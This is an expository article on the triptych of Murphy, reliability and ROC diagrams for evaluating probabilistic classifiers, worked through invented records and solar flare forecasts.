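# The triptych for evaluating probabilistic classifiers, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting, Jordan and Vogel

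## What the paper proposes and what it means to judge a probability forecast

The triptych is a set of three diagrams for judging probability forecasts of events that either happen or do not, such as rain tomorrow, a recession next quarter or a family's eviction. Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting, Alexander Jordan and Peter Vogel proposed it in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2023), published in the International Journal of Forecasting. In machine learning, a method that issues such forecasts is called a probabilistic classifier. The Murphy curve shows how much loss a forecast's errors cause people who act on it at different levels of risk. The reliability curve compares the stated probabilities with how often the event then occurs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well the forecast separates the occasions on which the event happens from the rest.

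The diagrams are meant to help compare several forecasters of the same event. The usual method gives each forecast a penalty, averages each forecaster's penalties and ranks the forecasters by their averages. Dimitriadis and colleagues accept that contests and leader boards need a single number like this. But the forecaster in second place cannot tell from it what to improve, and a user cannot tell whether the winner is better for every purpose or only for some.

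### Records, scores and honest forecasting

An evaluation starts from a forecast record, a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Here xᵢ is the probability that the forecaster stated on occasion i, and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The base rate is the share of ones among the outcomes. It doesn't depend on the forecasts, so it is the same for everyone who forecast the same occasions.

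A scoring rule S(x, y) assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast x and outcome y. The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 article by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (x − y)². A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is −log x after an event and −log(1 − x) after a non-event. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. The Brier score of a single forecast is at most 1, whereas the logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast gave zero probability to what happened.

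A scoring rule is proper if its expected penalty is lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The absolute difference |x − y| is not proper. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.3, reporting 0.3 brings an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while reporting 0 brings only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by calling rain impossible.

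The Brier score passes this test. If the event has probability p and the forecaster reports x, the expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The squared term is zero only at x = p, so the true probability is the unique best report. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, since the derivative of its expected value, −p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x), is zero only at x = p. The misclassification rate, which counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects the same score from reporting 0.99.

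The remaining term, p(1 − p), is a penalty that no forecaster can avoid without knowing more about the individual case. For the same reason, a Brier score is meaningless without the base rate. Always forecasting the base rate r gives a mean Brier score of r(1 − r). In the paper's solar flare data, that score is 0.211 for the weaker class of flare, which occurred on 30.3 percent of days, and about 0.034 for the stronger class, which occurred on 3.5 percent. So a mean score of 0.10 would be excellent for the weaker class but very poor for the stronger one.

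### Two ways to be good

Calibration means that forecast probabilities match how often the event happens. When a calibrated forecaster says 0.2, the event happens a fifth of the time, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses. Formally, the probability of the event given the forecast value x equals x. Users can therefore treat calibrated forecasts as probabilities without adjusting them, for instance when weighing the cost of a precaution against the damage it would prevent.

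Discrimination is the ability to give higher values to cases where the event is more likely. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every stated probability would change calibration but not discrimination.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell event days from quiet ones, and the reverse is also possible. In an invented record of ten days, the event happens on five. One forecaster says 0.5 every day. This matches the base rate, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help identify the days on which the event will happen. A second forecaster says 0.9 before each of the five events and 0.7 before each of the five quiet days. These forecasts separate the two kinds of day perfectly, but they are badly calibrated, because the event never happened on the days when it was given a 70 percent chance.

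The constant forecaster scores 0.25 every day. The ranker scores 0.01 on five days and 0.49 on the other five, which also averages 0.25. Their Brier scores are therefore equal, although hardly anyone who had to act on the forecasts would regard them as interchangeable. Someone who knew the ranker's habits could read 0.9 as "yes" and 0.7 as "no" and be right on all ten days. The constant forecaster cannot be corrected this way, because any rule for translating 0.5 into another number gives the same number every day. Poor calibration can be corrected afterwards if there are enough past cases to learn the correction from and the forecaster's habits persist, but improving poor discrimination requires better information or better use of it.

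### When sound scoring rules disagree

Even a good scoring rule doesn't always settle who is better overall. Changing the ranker's forecast for the quiet days from 0.7 to 0.72 is enough to show this.

| Forecaster | Before events | Before quiet days | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Ranker | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.655 |
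| Ranker, altered | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.264 | 0.689 |

The altered ranker now scores worse than the constant forecaster under the Brier score but still scores better under the logarithmic score. Both rules are strictly proper, so propriety can't be used to choose between them. Strict propriety means that a forecaster gets the best expected score for an event by reporting the probability they believe, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one forecaster's overconfidence against another's ignorance.

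The same thing happens with real forecasts. For the weaker class of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a mean Brier score of 0.184 for ASSA, the forecast of the Korean Space Weather Agency, and 0.193 for MCSTAT, a forecast from Trinity College Dublin, so ASSA is ahead by that measure. But ASSA's mean logarithmic score is infinite, while MCSTAT's is 0.587. On at least one day ASSA gave zero probability to what then happened, and one such day is enough to make the mean infinite.

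How severely a scoring rule should penalize calling a very improbable event impossible is a matter of values. In the preprint of their article, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) quoted the economist Reinhard Selten, who wrote in 1998 that the logarithmic rule treats this as "an unforgivable sin" and found that judgment unacceptable. A user who could be ruined by one unforeseen event might well want the severe penalty.

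Statisticians have long known that such reversals are possible. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace the idea to work by Allan Murphy in 1977 and Mark Schervish in 1989, among others. They also cite Holzmann and Eulert (2014), who showed that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster wins under every proper scoring rule. Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions, because they misjudge the evidence they have and each often knows something the others do not.

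Scoring rules can rank forecasters differently because they give different weights to different users' losses. Someone deciding whether to act on a forecast has a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is worth it, which depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed event. Subject to technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much each user's losses count, and Dimitriadis and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another. Instead of choosing one, they plot the loss at every threshold, in what is called a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's at every threshold, that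 forecaster is at least as good under every proper scoring rule.

### From lecture to journal

The name "triptych" predates the paper. Gneiting and Vogel (2019) used it in *Evaluating Classifier Performance*, a three-part lecture they gave at the GridKa School on 26 August 2019. The last part was titled "Tools for evaluating probabilistic classifiers: A triptych", and they illustrated the word with the Merode Altarpiece, a three-panelled painting by Robert Campin from about 1427–32.

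The lecture approached the subject through ROC curves, which the speakers called "outrageously popular". They objected that ROC curves measure only a forecast's potential and ignore both its calibration and its actual value to a decision maker, so they advised using ROC curves together with reliability and Murphy diagrams. Their example, rain over the West Sahel in the 2014 monsoon season, compared a raw ensemble forecast (the share of 50 weather model runs that produce rain) with two statistically corrected versions and a forecast based only on past observations. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of discrimination, was 0.77 for the raw ensemble, 0.76 for both corrected versions and 0.72 for the forecast from past observations. Statistical correction often aims to make the probabilities trustworthy, but the area under the curve does not measure whether it succeeds.

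The preprint followed more than three years later and is dated 27 January 2023. Dimitriadis and Jordan released the data and code on 18 August 2023 as a *Replication package* (2023), and the journal's editor-in-chief reproduced the results on 7 October 2023. This check is useful for a paper with so many computed curves because it confirms that the published numbers follow from the published data and code. It doesn't show whether these are the right three diagrams to draw. The article appeared online in 2023, and the printed version (2024) is in volume 40, issue 3, pages 1101–1122.

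### What the authors inherited and what they added

None of the three diagrams was new. ROC curves came out of signal detection research and had been popular in the life sciences and machine learning for decades. Reliability diagrams have a long history in weather forecasting. The version in the triptych comes from CORP, a method that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan introduced in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020). Older reliability diagrams sort the forecasts into bins, and the picture can change with the analyst's choice of bins. CORP uses an algorithm from the 1950s to choose the bins. It also splits a mean score into parts for miscalibration, discrimination and the inherent uncertainty of the event.

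Ehm and colleagues (2016) gave the Murphy curve its present name and developed it for a wide class of forecasts, including forecasts of means and quantiles. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri had already plotted the same curve for yes-or-no events in *Brier Curves* (2011). The cost curves then used in machine learning showed a classifier's loss on the assumption that the user knows the best possible threshold for each situation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered this too optimistic, because a threshold that is best on old data may not be best on new data. *Brier Curves* instead assumes that each user acts whenever the forecast probability exceeds that user's own threshold. It plots the resulting loss and proves that the area under the curve is the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge this precedent.

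They also name earlier joint displays, including one in Peter Flach's encyclopedia entry *Classifier Calibration* (2017) and one in Taillardat and Mestre's *From research to applications* (2020), a study of forecasts at the French weather service. To evaluate forecasts of whether more than 0.1 millimetres of rain would fall in an hour, Taillardat and Mestre drew a ROC curve and a reliability diagram in a single panel. Next to it they drew a performance diagram, which relates the share of events that were forecast to the share of warnings that were correct. The figure has no Murphy curve, so nothing in it covers all proper scoring rules at once.

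Dimitriadis and colleagues claim as new their argument that these three displays form an "argumentatively complete" set, and their use of CORP to connect them. They also introduce the MCB–DSC plot for contests with too many entrants to compare curve by curve. It shows each forecaster as a single point, with miscalibration on one axis and discrimination on the other. Finally, they prove new theorems on how the displays relate, chiefly that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as often as their Murphy curves do.

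The theorems require perfect calibration, which is a demanding condition. The claim that the three diagrams are complete rests on an argument rather than a theorem. The Murphy curve covers every proper scoring rule but cannot show why a forecast does badly. The possible reasons are poor calibration, which the reliability diagram shows, and poor discrimination, which the ROC curve shows. This argument is persuasive as long as the reliability and ROC curves keep the two faults separate. With a finite record, whether they do depends on how one draws them.

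## How the three diagrams are drawn, worked on eight forecasts

An invented record of eight occasions is short enough to draw all three diagrams by hand. The event happened on four of the occasions, so the base rate is 0.5. In order of the forecast value, the record reads:

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

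The forecaster mostly got the order right, except for the event that followed a forecast of 0.2 and the non-event that followed a forecast of 0.7.

### The Murphy curve

If a user acts whenever the forecast exceeds a decision threshold θ, acting when no event follows is a false alarm, and not acting when one does is a miss. The elementary score is 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a miss. If the forecast equals θ exactly, the score is 2θ(1 − θ) whether or not the event occurs. Otherwise it is 0.

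At θ = 0.25 the penalty is 0.5 for a false alarm and 1.5 for a miss, which suits someone who considers a miss three times as bad. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is 2θ(1 − p) for acting and 2(1 − θ)p for not acting, so acting is better exactly when p is above θ. At p = θ both are 2θ(1 − θ), which is why a tie gets that penalty. Ehm and colleagues read the score as regret over an investment that costs θ and returns 1 if the event happens. An investor who buys loses θ if the event doesn't happen, and one who doesn't buy misses a profit of 1 − θ if it does. These regrets are half the elementary scores.

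Three thresholds give three points on the curve. The last column shows the score for someone who forecasts the base rate, 0.5, every time.

| θ | False alarms | Misses | Mean elementary score | Always forecasting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 (at 0.3, 0.4, 0.7) | 1 (at 0.2) | (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5)/8 = 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 (at 0.7) | 1 (at 0.2) | (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/8 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 (at 0.2, 0.6) | (2 × 0.5)/8 = 0.125 | 0.25 |

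The forecasts halve the loss for users with thresholds of 0.5 or 0.75. A user with a threshold of 0.25 would have done better to ignore the forecasts and act every time, because the one miss added so much to the loss.

The curve's height at θ = 0.5 is the misclassification rate, here two out of eight, and the area under the curve is the mean Brier score. After a non-event, a forecast of x causes a false alarm at every threshold below x, which adds up to ∫₀ˣ 2θ dθ = x². After an event, it causes a miss at every threshold above x, which adds up to ∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)². These are the Brier scores for the two outcomes. The eight forecasts' scores sum to 1.60, so the area is 0.20.

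Other proper scoring rules come from the same sums with unequal weights. For a smooth rule the argument takes a few lines. Write s₀(x) for the penalty after a non-event and s₁(x) for the penalty after an event, and let a perfect forecast cost nothing. A forecaster who believes p expects p s₁(x) + (1 − p) s₀(x). If the rule is proper, this is lowest at x = p, so

p s₁′(p) + (1 − p) s₀′(p) = 0 for every p.

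The two slopes must therefore stand in a fixed proportion: s₀′(θ) = 2θ h(θ) and s₁′(θ) = −2(1 − θ) h(θ) for some function h. The expected penalty then has slope 2h(x)(x − p), so h cannot be negative, or p would no longer be the best report. Adding up the slopes gives

s₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ 2θ h(θ) dθ and s₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − θ) h(θ) dθ,

which are the elementary scores averaged with weight h(θ). The Brier score has h = 1 throughout, and the logarithmic score has h(θ) = 1/(2θ(1 − θ)). For rules with jumps, such as the misclassification rate, the weight sits on single thresholds. Ehm and colleagues trace this representation for yes-or-no events to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish (1989).

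Because no weight is negative, a forecaster whose Murphy curve is lower everywhere does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. If two curves cross, each forecaster does better under some proper rules, because the elementary scores are themselves proper.

### The reliability curve

Checking calibration requires the event frequency at each forecast value, but each value in the invented record occurs only once. The traditional remedy is to group the forecasts into bins and plot each bin's event frequency against its average forecast. With two bins split at 0.5, the average forecasts and the event frequencies are both 0.25 and 0.75, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. With four bins of equal width, the average forecasts are 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85, but the event frequencies are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the forecaster looks erratic.

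Longer records can have the same problem. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) uses 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. For one statistically corrected forecast, diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equally wide bins looked drastically different. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts didn't remove the instability, typically because the same forecast value recurred at the boundary between bins.

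Instead of requiring a choice of bins, CORP assumes only that the event does not become less likely as the forecast rises. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. The algorithm starts with the outcomes ordered from lowest to highest forecast. Wherever a group has a higher event frequency than the group after it, it merges the two and gives every member the event frequency of the merged group. It stops when no such pair remains.

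| Step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.4 to that group | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.6 and 0.7 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row contains the recalibrated forecasts. The reliability curve plots them against the original values and joins the points with straight lines. Its flat stretches are the bins, which the data now determine. The curve lies above the diagonal at 0.2 and below it at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. For example, the forecast of 0.7 belongs to a bin in which the event happened half the time.

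The monotonicity assumption is usually reasonable, since practitioners tend to dismiss a falling stretch in a reliability diagram as noise. However, it prevents CORP from showing when an event really is rarer at a forecast of 0.4 than at 0.2. The assumption also makes the estimate more accurate. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated calibrated forecasts in samples of 128 to 8,192 cases, and CORP had a smaller mean squared error than several binning schemes at every sample size. In further simulations, using very few bins was slightly more accurate, but only when the event frequency hardly rose with the forecast. An estimate with a fixed number of bins also generally stays biased, no matter how many forecasts are recorded.

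### Splitting the mean score

The recalibrated forecasts also make it possible to say how much of a mean score is due to poor calibration. The calculation needs the mean score of the original forecasts (S), of the recalibrated ones (C) and of a constant forecast of the base rate (R). Under the Brier score these are 0.200, 0.146 and 0.250. Then

- miscalibration, MCB = S − C = 0.054, is what recalibration would save;
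- discrimination, DSC = R − C = 0.104, is how far the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant one;
- uncertainty, UNC = R = 0.250, depends only on the outcomes.

The mean score equals MCB − DSC + UNC, since C and R cancel. The same recipe works for any proper scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Mean score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.250 |
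| Logarithmic score | 0.578 | 0.166 | 0.281 | 0.693 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the split is always exact and that MCB and DSC are never negative. The proof relies on the PAV algorithm, which has no settings to tune. Among all ways of replacing the forecasts with values that never fall as the forecast rises, its output has the lowest mean score under every proper scoring rule. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) contains a proof for all regular rules, where earlier results covered only convex ones. Leaving the forecasts unchanged and setting them all to the base rate are both such replacements. Neither can have a lower mean score than the PAV values, so S − C and R − C are at least zero.

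If the scoring rule is strictly proper, MCB is zero only for calibrated forecasts. The misclassification rate is not strictly proper, so its MCB can be zero for miscalibrated forecasts, as it is here. Recalibration moves both 0.6 and 0.7 to one half, which adds half an error on the event and removes half an error on the non-event, leaving the total unchanged.

The classical split of the Brier score, which Allan Murphy published in 1973, uses the event frequency at each distinct forecast value. It agrees with CORP when those frequencies never fall as the forecast rises. In the invented record, every forecast value occurs only once, so each frequency is just the outcome. The classical split would therefore put miscalibration at 0.20 and discrimination at 0.25, the value for a perfect discriminator. Pooling avoids this absurd result, but the PAV step can still overfit, as when it turns 0.8 and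 0.9 into certainty based on two occasions. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) guards against overfitting by estimating the recalibration on separate data.

At Niamey, the raw weather model ensemble had a mean Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.232 of a statistically corrected version. The raw ensemble had higher discrimination than the corrected version, 0.044 against 0.030, but scored worse because its miscalibration was 0.066 against 0.018. After PAV recalibration on the same 92 days, the raw ensemble scores better, with 0.200 against 0.214. The R package *triptych* draws the three diagrams and computes these score components for any set of forecasts.

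### The ROC curve

A ROC curve plots the hit rate, the share of events with forecasts above a threshold, against the false alarm rate, the share of non-events with forecasts above it. Start with the threshold above 0.9, where both rates are zero, and lower it. Each time it passes the forecast for an event, the curve goes up by a quarter, because there are four events. Each time it passes the forecast for a non-event, the curve goes right by a quarter. With the false alarm rate written first, the invented record gives

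(0, 0), (0, 0.25), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.75), (0.75, 0.75), (0.75, 1), (1, 1).

The area under this curve, the AUC, is 0.75. This is the probability that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, which was true for 12 of the 16 possible pairs. Statisticians disagree about whether the AUC is a fair way to rank forecasters, but it is easy to interpret as a measure of discrimination.

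The recalibrated forecasts take only four values, so their curve has fewer corners:

(0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 1), (1, 1).

This is the concave hull of the original curve, the lowest concave curve that nowhere falls below it. The AUC rises to 0.84. The PAV step produces the concave hull for any record. Within a merged group, the slope of the curve depends on the ratio of events to non-events. After the PAV step, this ratio never increases as the threshold falls, so the curve never gets steeper from left to right. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) states the result as a theorem and notes that Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil pointed out the link in 2007.

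The triptych uses the concave version of the ROC curve, which *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* strongly recommends for real data. Acting whenever a forecast exceeds a threshold makes sense only if the event is more likely when the forecast is higher. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that a ROC curve is concave exactly when this condition holds. They cite Pesce and colleagues (2010), who called it irrational, and in medicine unethical, to use a decision variable directly when its ROC curve is not concave.

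In the invented record, a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 yields a false alarm rate of 0.5 and a hit rate of 0.75. If the user instead tosses a coin on each occasion to choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.15, the expected false alarm rate stays at 0.5, but the expected hit rate rises to 0.875, which is on the hull. A dent in the curve thus reflects poor use of the forecasts as well as a limit to their information. Removing the dents lets a reader compare discrimination alone, although on a short record some of the improvement is overfitting.

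### How the diagrams are connected

Three results in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* connect the panels. Fact A, which goes back to work by Schervish and by Holzmann and Eulert, is that recalibrating a miscalibrated forecast improves its Murphy curve. This holds on a finite record because the PAV algorithm is optimal for proper scores, which include the elementary scores. Recalibrating the eight forecasts halves the loss at θ = 0.25, from 0.375 to 0.1875, and leaves it unchanged at 0.5 and 0.75.

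In the paper's example, an event's true probability p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports p, and a timid one reports 3/8 + p/4, which stays between 0.375 and 0.625. Their ROC curves are identical because both rank the cases in the same order, but the timid forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.214, compared with 0.167 for the first.

Fact B is the new theorem that two calibrated forecasters' ROC curves cross as often as their Murphy curves. The proof rests on a lemma that expresses both comparisons through the distributions of the forecasts. Let F(x) be the share of forecasts at or below x, and r the base rate. For a calibrated forecaster the Murphy curve is

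M(θ) = 2θ(1 − r) − 2∫₀^θ F(x) dx.

For the eight recalibrated forecasts, the formula gives the same value at x = 0.25 as before. When x is below 1/3, only one of the eight forecasts is at or below x, so M(0.25) = 0.25 − 2 × 0.25/8 = 0.1875. The outcomes affect the formula only through the base rate, because calibration fixes the share of events at each forecast value.

For two calibrated forecasters with distributions F₁ and F₂, half the difference between their Murphy curves is therefore

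∫₀^θ (F₂(x) − F₁(x)) dx.

To compare the ROC curves, the lemma pairs the points at which both forecasters leave the same share c of occasions below the threshold. Let Q(α) be the inverse of F, the value at or below which a share α of the forecasts lies. The difference between the ROC curves is then, up to scale,

∫₀^c (Q₁(α) − Q₂(α)) dα.

Negative values favour forecaster 1 in both formulas.

When F₁ and F₂ are drawn in one square, the Murphy integral adds up the area between them from left to right, counting it as positive where F₂ is higher and negative where F₁ is higher. The ROC integral adds up the same area from bottom to top, with the same signs. Wherever F₁ and F₂ cross, both integrals have covered the same regions, so they are equal. Between crossings, each integral only rises or only falls, so if one changes sign there, the other must too. The argument requires a finite number of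 crossings, which every finite record guarantees.

The paper's Scenario B has two such crossings. The true probability p again varies evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster 1 reports p when it is below 1/4 or above 3/4, and 1/2 otherwise. Forecaster 2 reports p when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise 1/8 or 7/8. Both are calibrated, since each rounded value is the average of the probabilities it replaces. At thresholds of 1/4 and 3/4, users of either forecaster act on the same occasions, so the Murphy curves meet there. The ROC curves meet at the corresponding points, (9/16, 15/16) and (1/16, 7/16). Forecaster 2 is better between the two thresholds, and forecaster 1 is better outside them. A reader who saw only the expected Brier scores, 0.177 for forecaster 1 and 0.169 for forecaster 2, would not learn that some users should prefer forecaster 1.

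Fact C covers the case where the curves don't cross. Of two calibrated forecasters, one is better on both the ROC and the Murphy curve exactly when that forecaster is sharper. Sharper means, roughly, that the forecasts are more spread out towards 0 and 1. Formally, the average of φ(X) over the sharper forecasts X is at least as large for every convex function φ, and larger for some. This affects the Murphy curve because ∫₀^θ F(x) dx equals the average of max(θ − X, 0), which is convex in X. More spread makes this average larger and the loss smaller. In the paper's example, four forecasters make ideal use of one, two, three and four independent sources of information, and each additional source improves both curves.

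Such a clean ordering may be uncommon. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) extend Fact B from yes-or-no events to quantities such as insurance claims. They replace ROC curves with Lorenz curves, which are familiar from studies of income inequality. They remark that Lorenz curves almost always cross in practice, and they derive weaker rankings for curves that cross only once.

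Facts B and C fail without calibration. The ranker who said 0.9 before every event and 0.7 before every quiet day has a perfect ROC curve, which lies above the constant forecaster's diagonal, but their Murphy curves cross. At a threshold of 0.6, the ranker's user acts every day and loses 0.6 on average, while the constant forecaster's user never acts and loses 0.4. At a threshold of 0.8, the ranker's user loses nothing and the constant forecaster's user loses 0.2.

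PAV-recalibrated forecasts are always calibrated on their own record, so the theorems do apply to them. Two forecasters' concave ROC curves therefore cross as often as the Murphy curves of their recalibrated forecasts. But the triptych's Murphy panel shows the original forecasts. If one forecaster has the higher concave ROC curve throughout but not the lower Murphy curve throughout, miscalibration must be the cause, and the reliability curves show which forecast values are miscalibrated.

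## Solar flares and thunderstorms: ranking the forecasts of public agencies

Solar flares are bursts of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio communication and satellites. Several agencies and universities publish daily forecasts of the probability of a flare the next day. Astronomers grade flares by peak X-ray intensity. A C1.0 flare reaches one millionth of a watt per square metre, an M1.0 flare ten times as much and an X1.0 flare a hundred times as much. The main example in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* uses forecasts from 2016 and 2017 that solar physicists gathered through a series of workshops.

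### Common flares

Eleven forecasters had predicted flares of class C1.0 or stronger (C1.0+), but many of the records had gaps. For a fair comparison, Dimitriadis and colleagues kept nine forecasters and the 577 days on which all nine had issued a forecast. A flare occurred on 30.3 percent of those days. Four of the nine scored as follows, with the constant forecast of the base rate for comparison:

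| Forecaster | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Brier score after recalibration | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 | 0.205 |
| SIDC (Royal Observatory of Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.263 |
| ASSA (Korean Space Weather Agency) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 | 0.273 |
| MCSTAT (Trinity College Dublin) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 | 0.275 |
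| Constant 0.303 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.303 |

NOAA's forecasts perform best on every measure. Its Murphy curve lies below ASSA's at every threshold, so users can prefer NOAA to ASSA without knowing their own threshold. The curve also lies below SIDC's at nearly every threshold.

The choice between ASSA and MCSTAT is harder. ASSA is almost as well calibrated as NOAA but discriminates worst of the four. MCSTAT discriminates about as well as SIDC but has the worst calibration. Their Murphy curves cross, with MCSTAT giving lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30 and ASSA above 0.50. A user with past forecasts could recalibrate MCSTAT, lowering its Brier score to about 0.159, well below ASSA's 0.177. The 0.159 is somewhat optimistic because the recalibration was fitted to the same 577 days used to compute the score.

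The direction of MCSTAT's error explains the crossing, but *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* describes it inconsistently. The introduction states that SIDC and MCSTAT overpredict, with reliability curves below the diagonal, while a later section attributes "substantial underprediction" to the same two forecasts. A curve below the diagonal means that flares were rarer than forecast, so "underprediction" is a slip. Overprediction also fits the Murphy curves, because it causes extra false alarms. These hurt users with high thresholds most, and those users do better with ASSA.

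### Rare flares and a forecaster who is always certain

For flares of class M1.0 or stronger, the comparison covers 17 forecasters on 431 days. Such flares occurred on only about 15 of those days, a base rate of 3.5 percent. NICT, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, issued only probabilities of 0 and 1. It had by far the best Brier score, but its mean logarithmic score is infinite.

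Both results follow from the shape of NICT's Murphy curve. If every forecast is 0 or 1, all users act on the same days, whatever their thresholds. If false alarms occur on a share a of days and misses on a share b, the mean elementary score is 2θa + 2(1 − θ)b, which is a straight line in θ. The area under this line is the mean Brier score, and it equals a + b, the share of days on which the forecast was wrong, so a forecaster who is seldom wrong gets a good Brier score.

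With a constant forecast of the base rate, users with thresholds near 0 always act and users with thresholds near 1 never do, and the loss approaches zero at both ends of the threshold range. The straight line, however, stays above zero near θ = 1 if there was even one false alarm, and near θ = 0 if there was even one miss. The logarithmic score puts most weight on these ends, which is why its mean is infinite. In the paper's Murphy diagram, NICT has the lowest loss at most thresholds but not at very high ones.

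NICT is therefore a good choice for users with middling thresholds and a poor one for those who can hardly tolerate a false alarm. Ranking by the Brier score favours the first group, while ranking by the logarithmic score gives much more weight to extreme thresholds. Under the logarithmic score, most of the 17 forecasters did worse than the constant forecast. NOAA did well under both scores, so it is the safer recommendation when the users' thresholds are unknown. With so few flare days, though, a few different outcomes could have changed the order.

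MCSTAT and ASSA again have opposite faults: MCSTAT separates the days well but overpredicts, and ASSA discriminates poorly.

### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Many researchers avoid choosing among scoring rules by ranking forecasters on AUC. The statistician David Hand objected in 2009 that using AUC also involves a choice, one that is hidden and worse. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) restates his argument.

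Take a calibrated forecaster and draw a user's threshold at random from that forecaster's own forecasts. In other words, pick a random case and use its forecast t as the threshold. The user loses 2t for each non-event ranked above t and 2(1 − t) for each event ranked below it. Because the forecasts are calibrated, t is also the probability that the picked case was itself an event. The expected loss therefore counts pairs of an event and a non-event in the wrong order, and with base rate r it comes to

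4r(1 − r)(1 − AUC).

The eight recalibrated forecasts in the invented record take the value 0 once, 1/3 three times, 1/2 twice and 1 twice. The mean elementary scores at those four thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so their average, weighted by how often each value occurs, is 5/32, or 0.156. The AUC is 0.84375, and 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.84375) is also 0.156.

Ranking by AUC amounts to averaging over users whose thresholds are distributed like the forecasts. A second forecaster with different forecasts would be judged by a different set of users, even on the same eight occasions. Hand and Anagnostopoulos object that the costs of mistakes depend on the problem and should not change with the forecaster. Their alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every forecaster, which by default peak at the base rate. They accept AUC as a measure of how well a forecast separates events from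 non-events.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the inconsistency comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They instead draw the relative cost of the two errors uniformly between 0 and 1, and independently use the forecast for a randomly chosen case as the threshold. The expected loss again falls linearly as AUC rises, now with the same distribution of costs for every forecaster. This removes the inconsistency, but it assumes that users choose thresholds without regard to their costs. When events and non-events are equally common, such users lose 0.25 on average even with a perfect ranking. It is hard to see why an agency would rank its forecasts by how well they serve these users.

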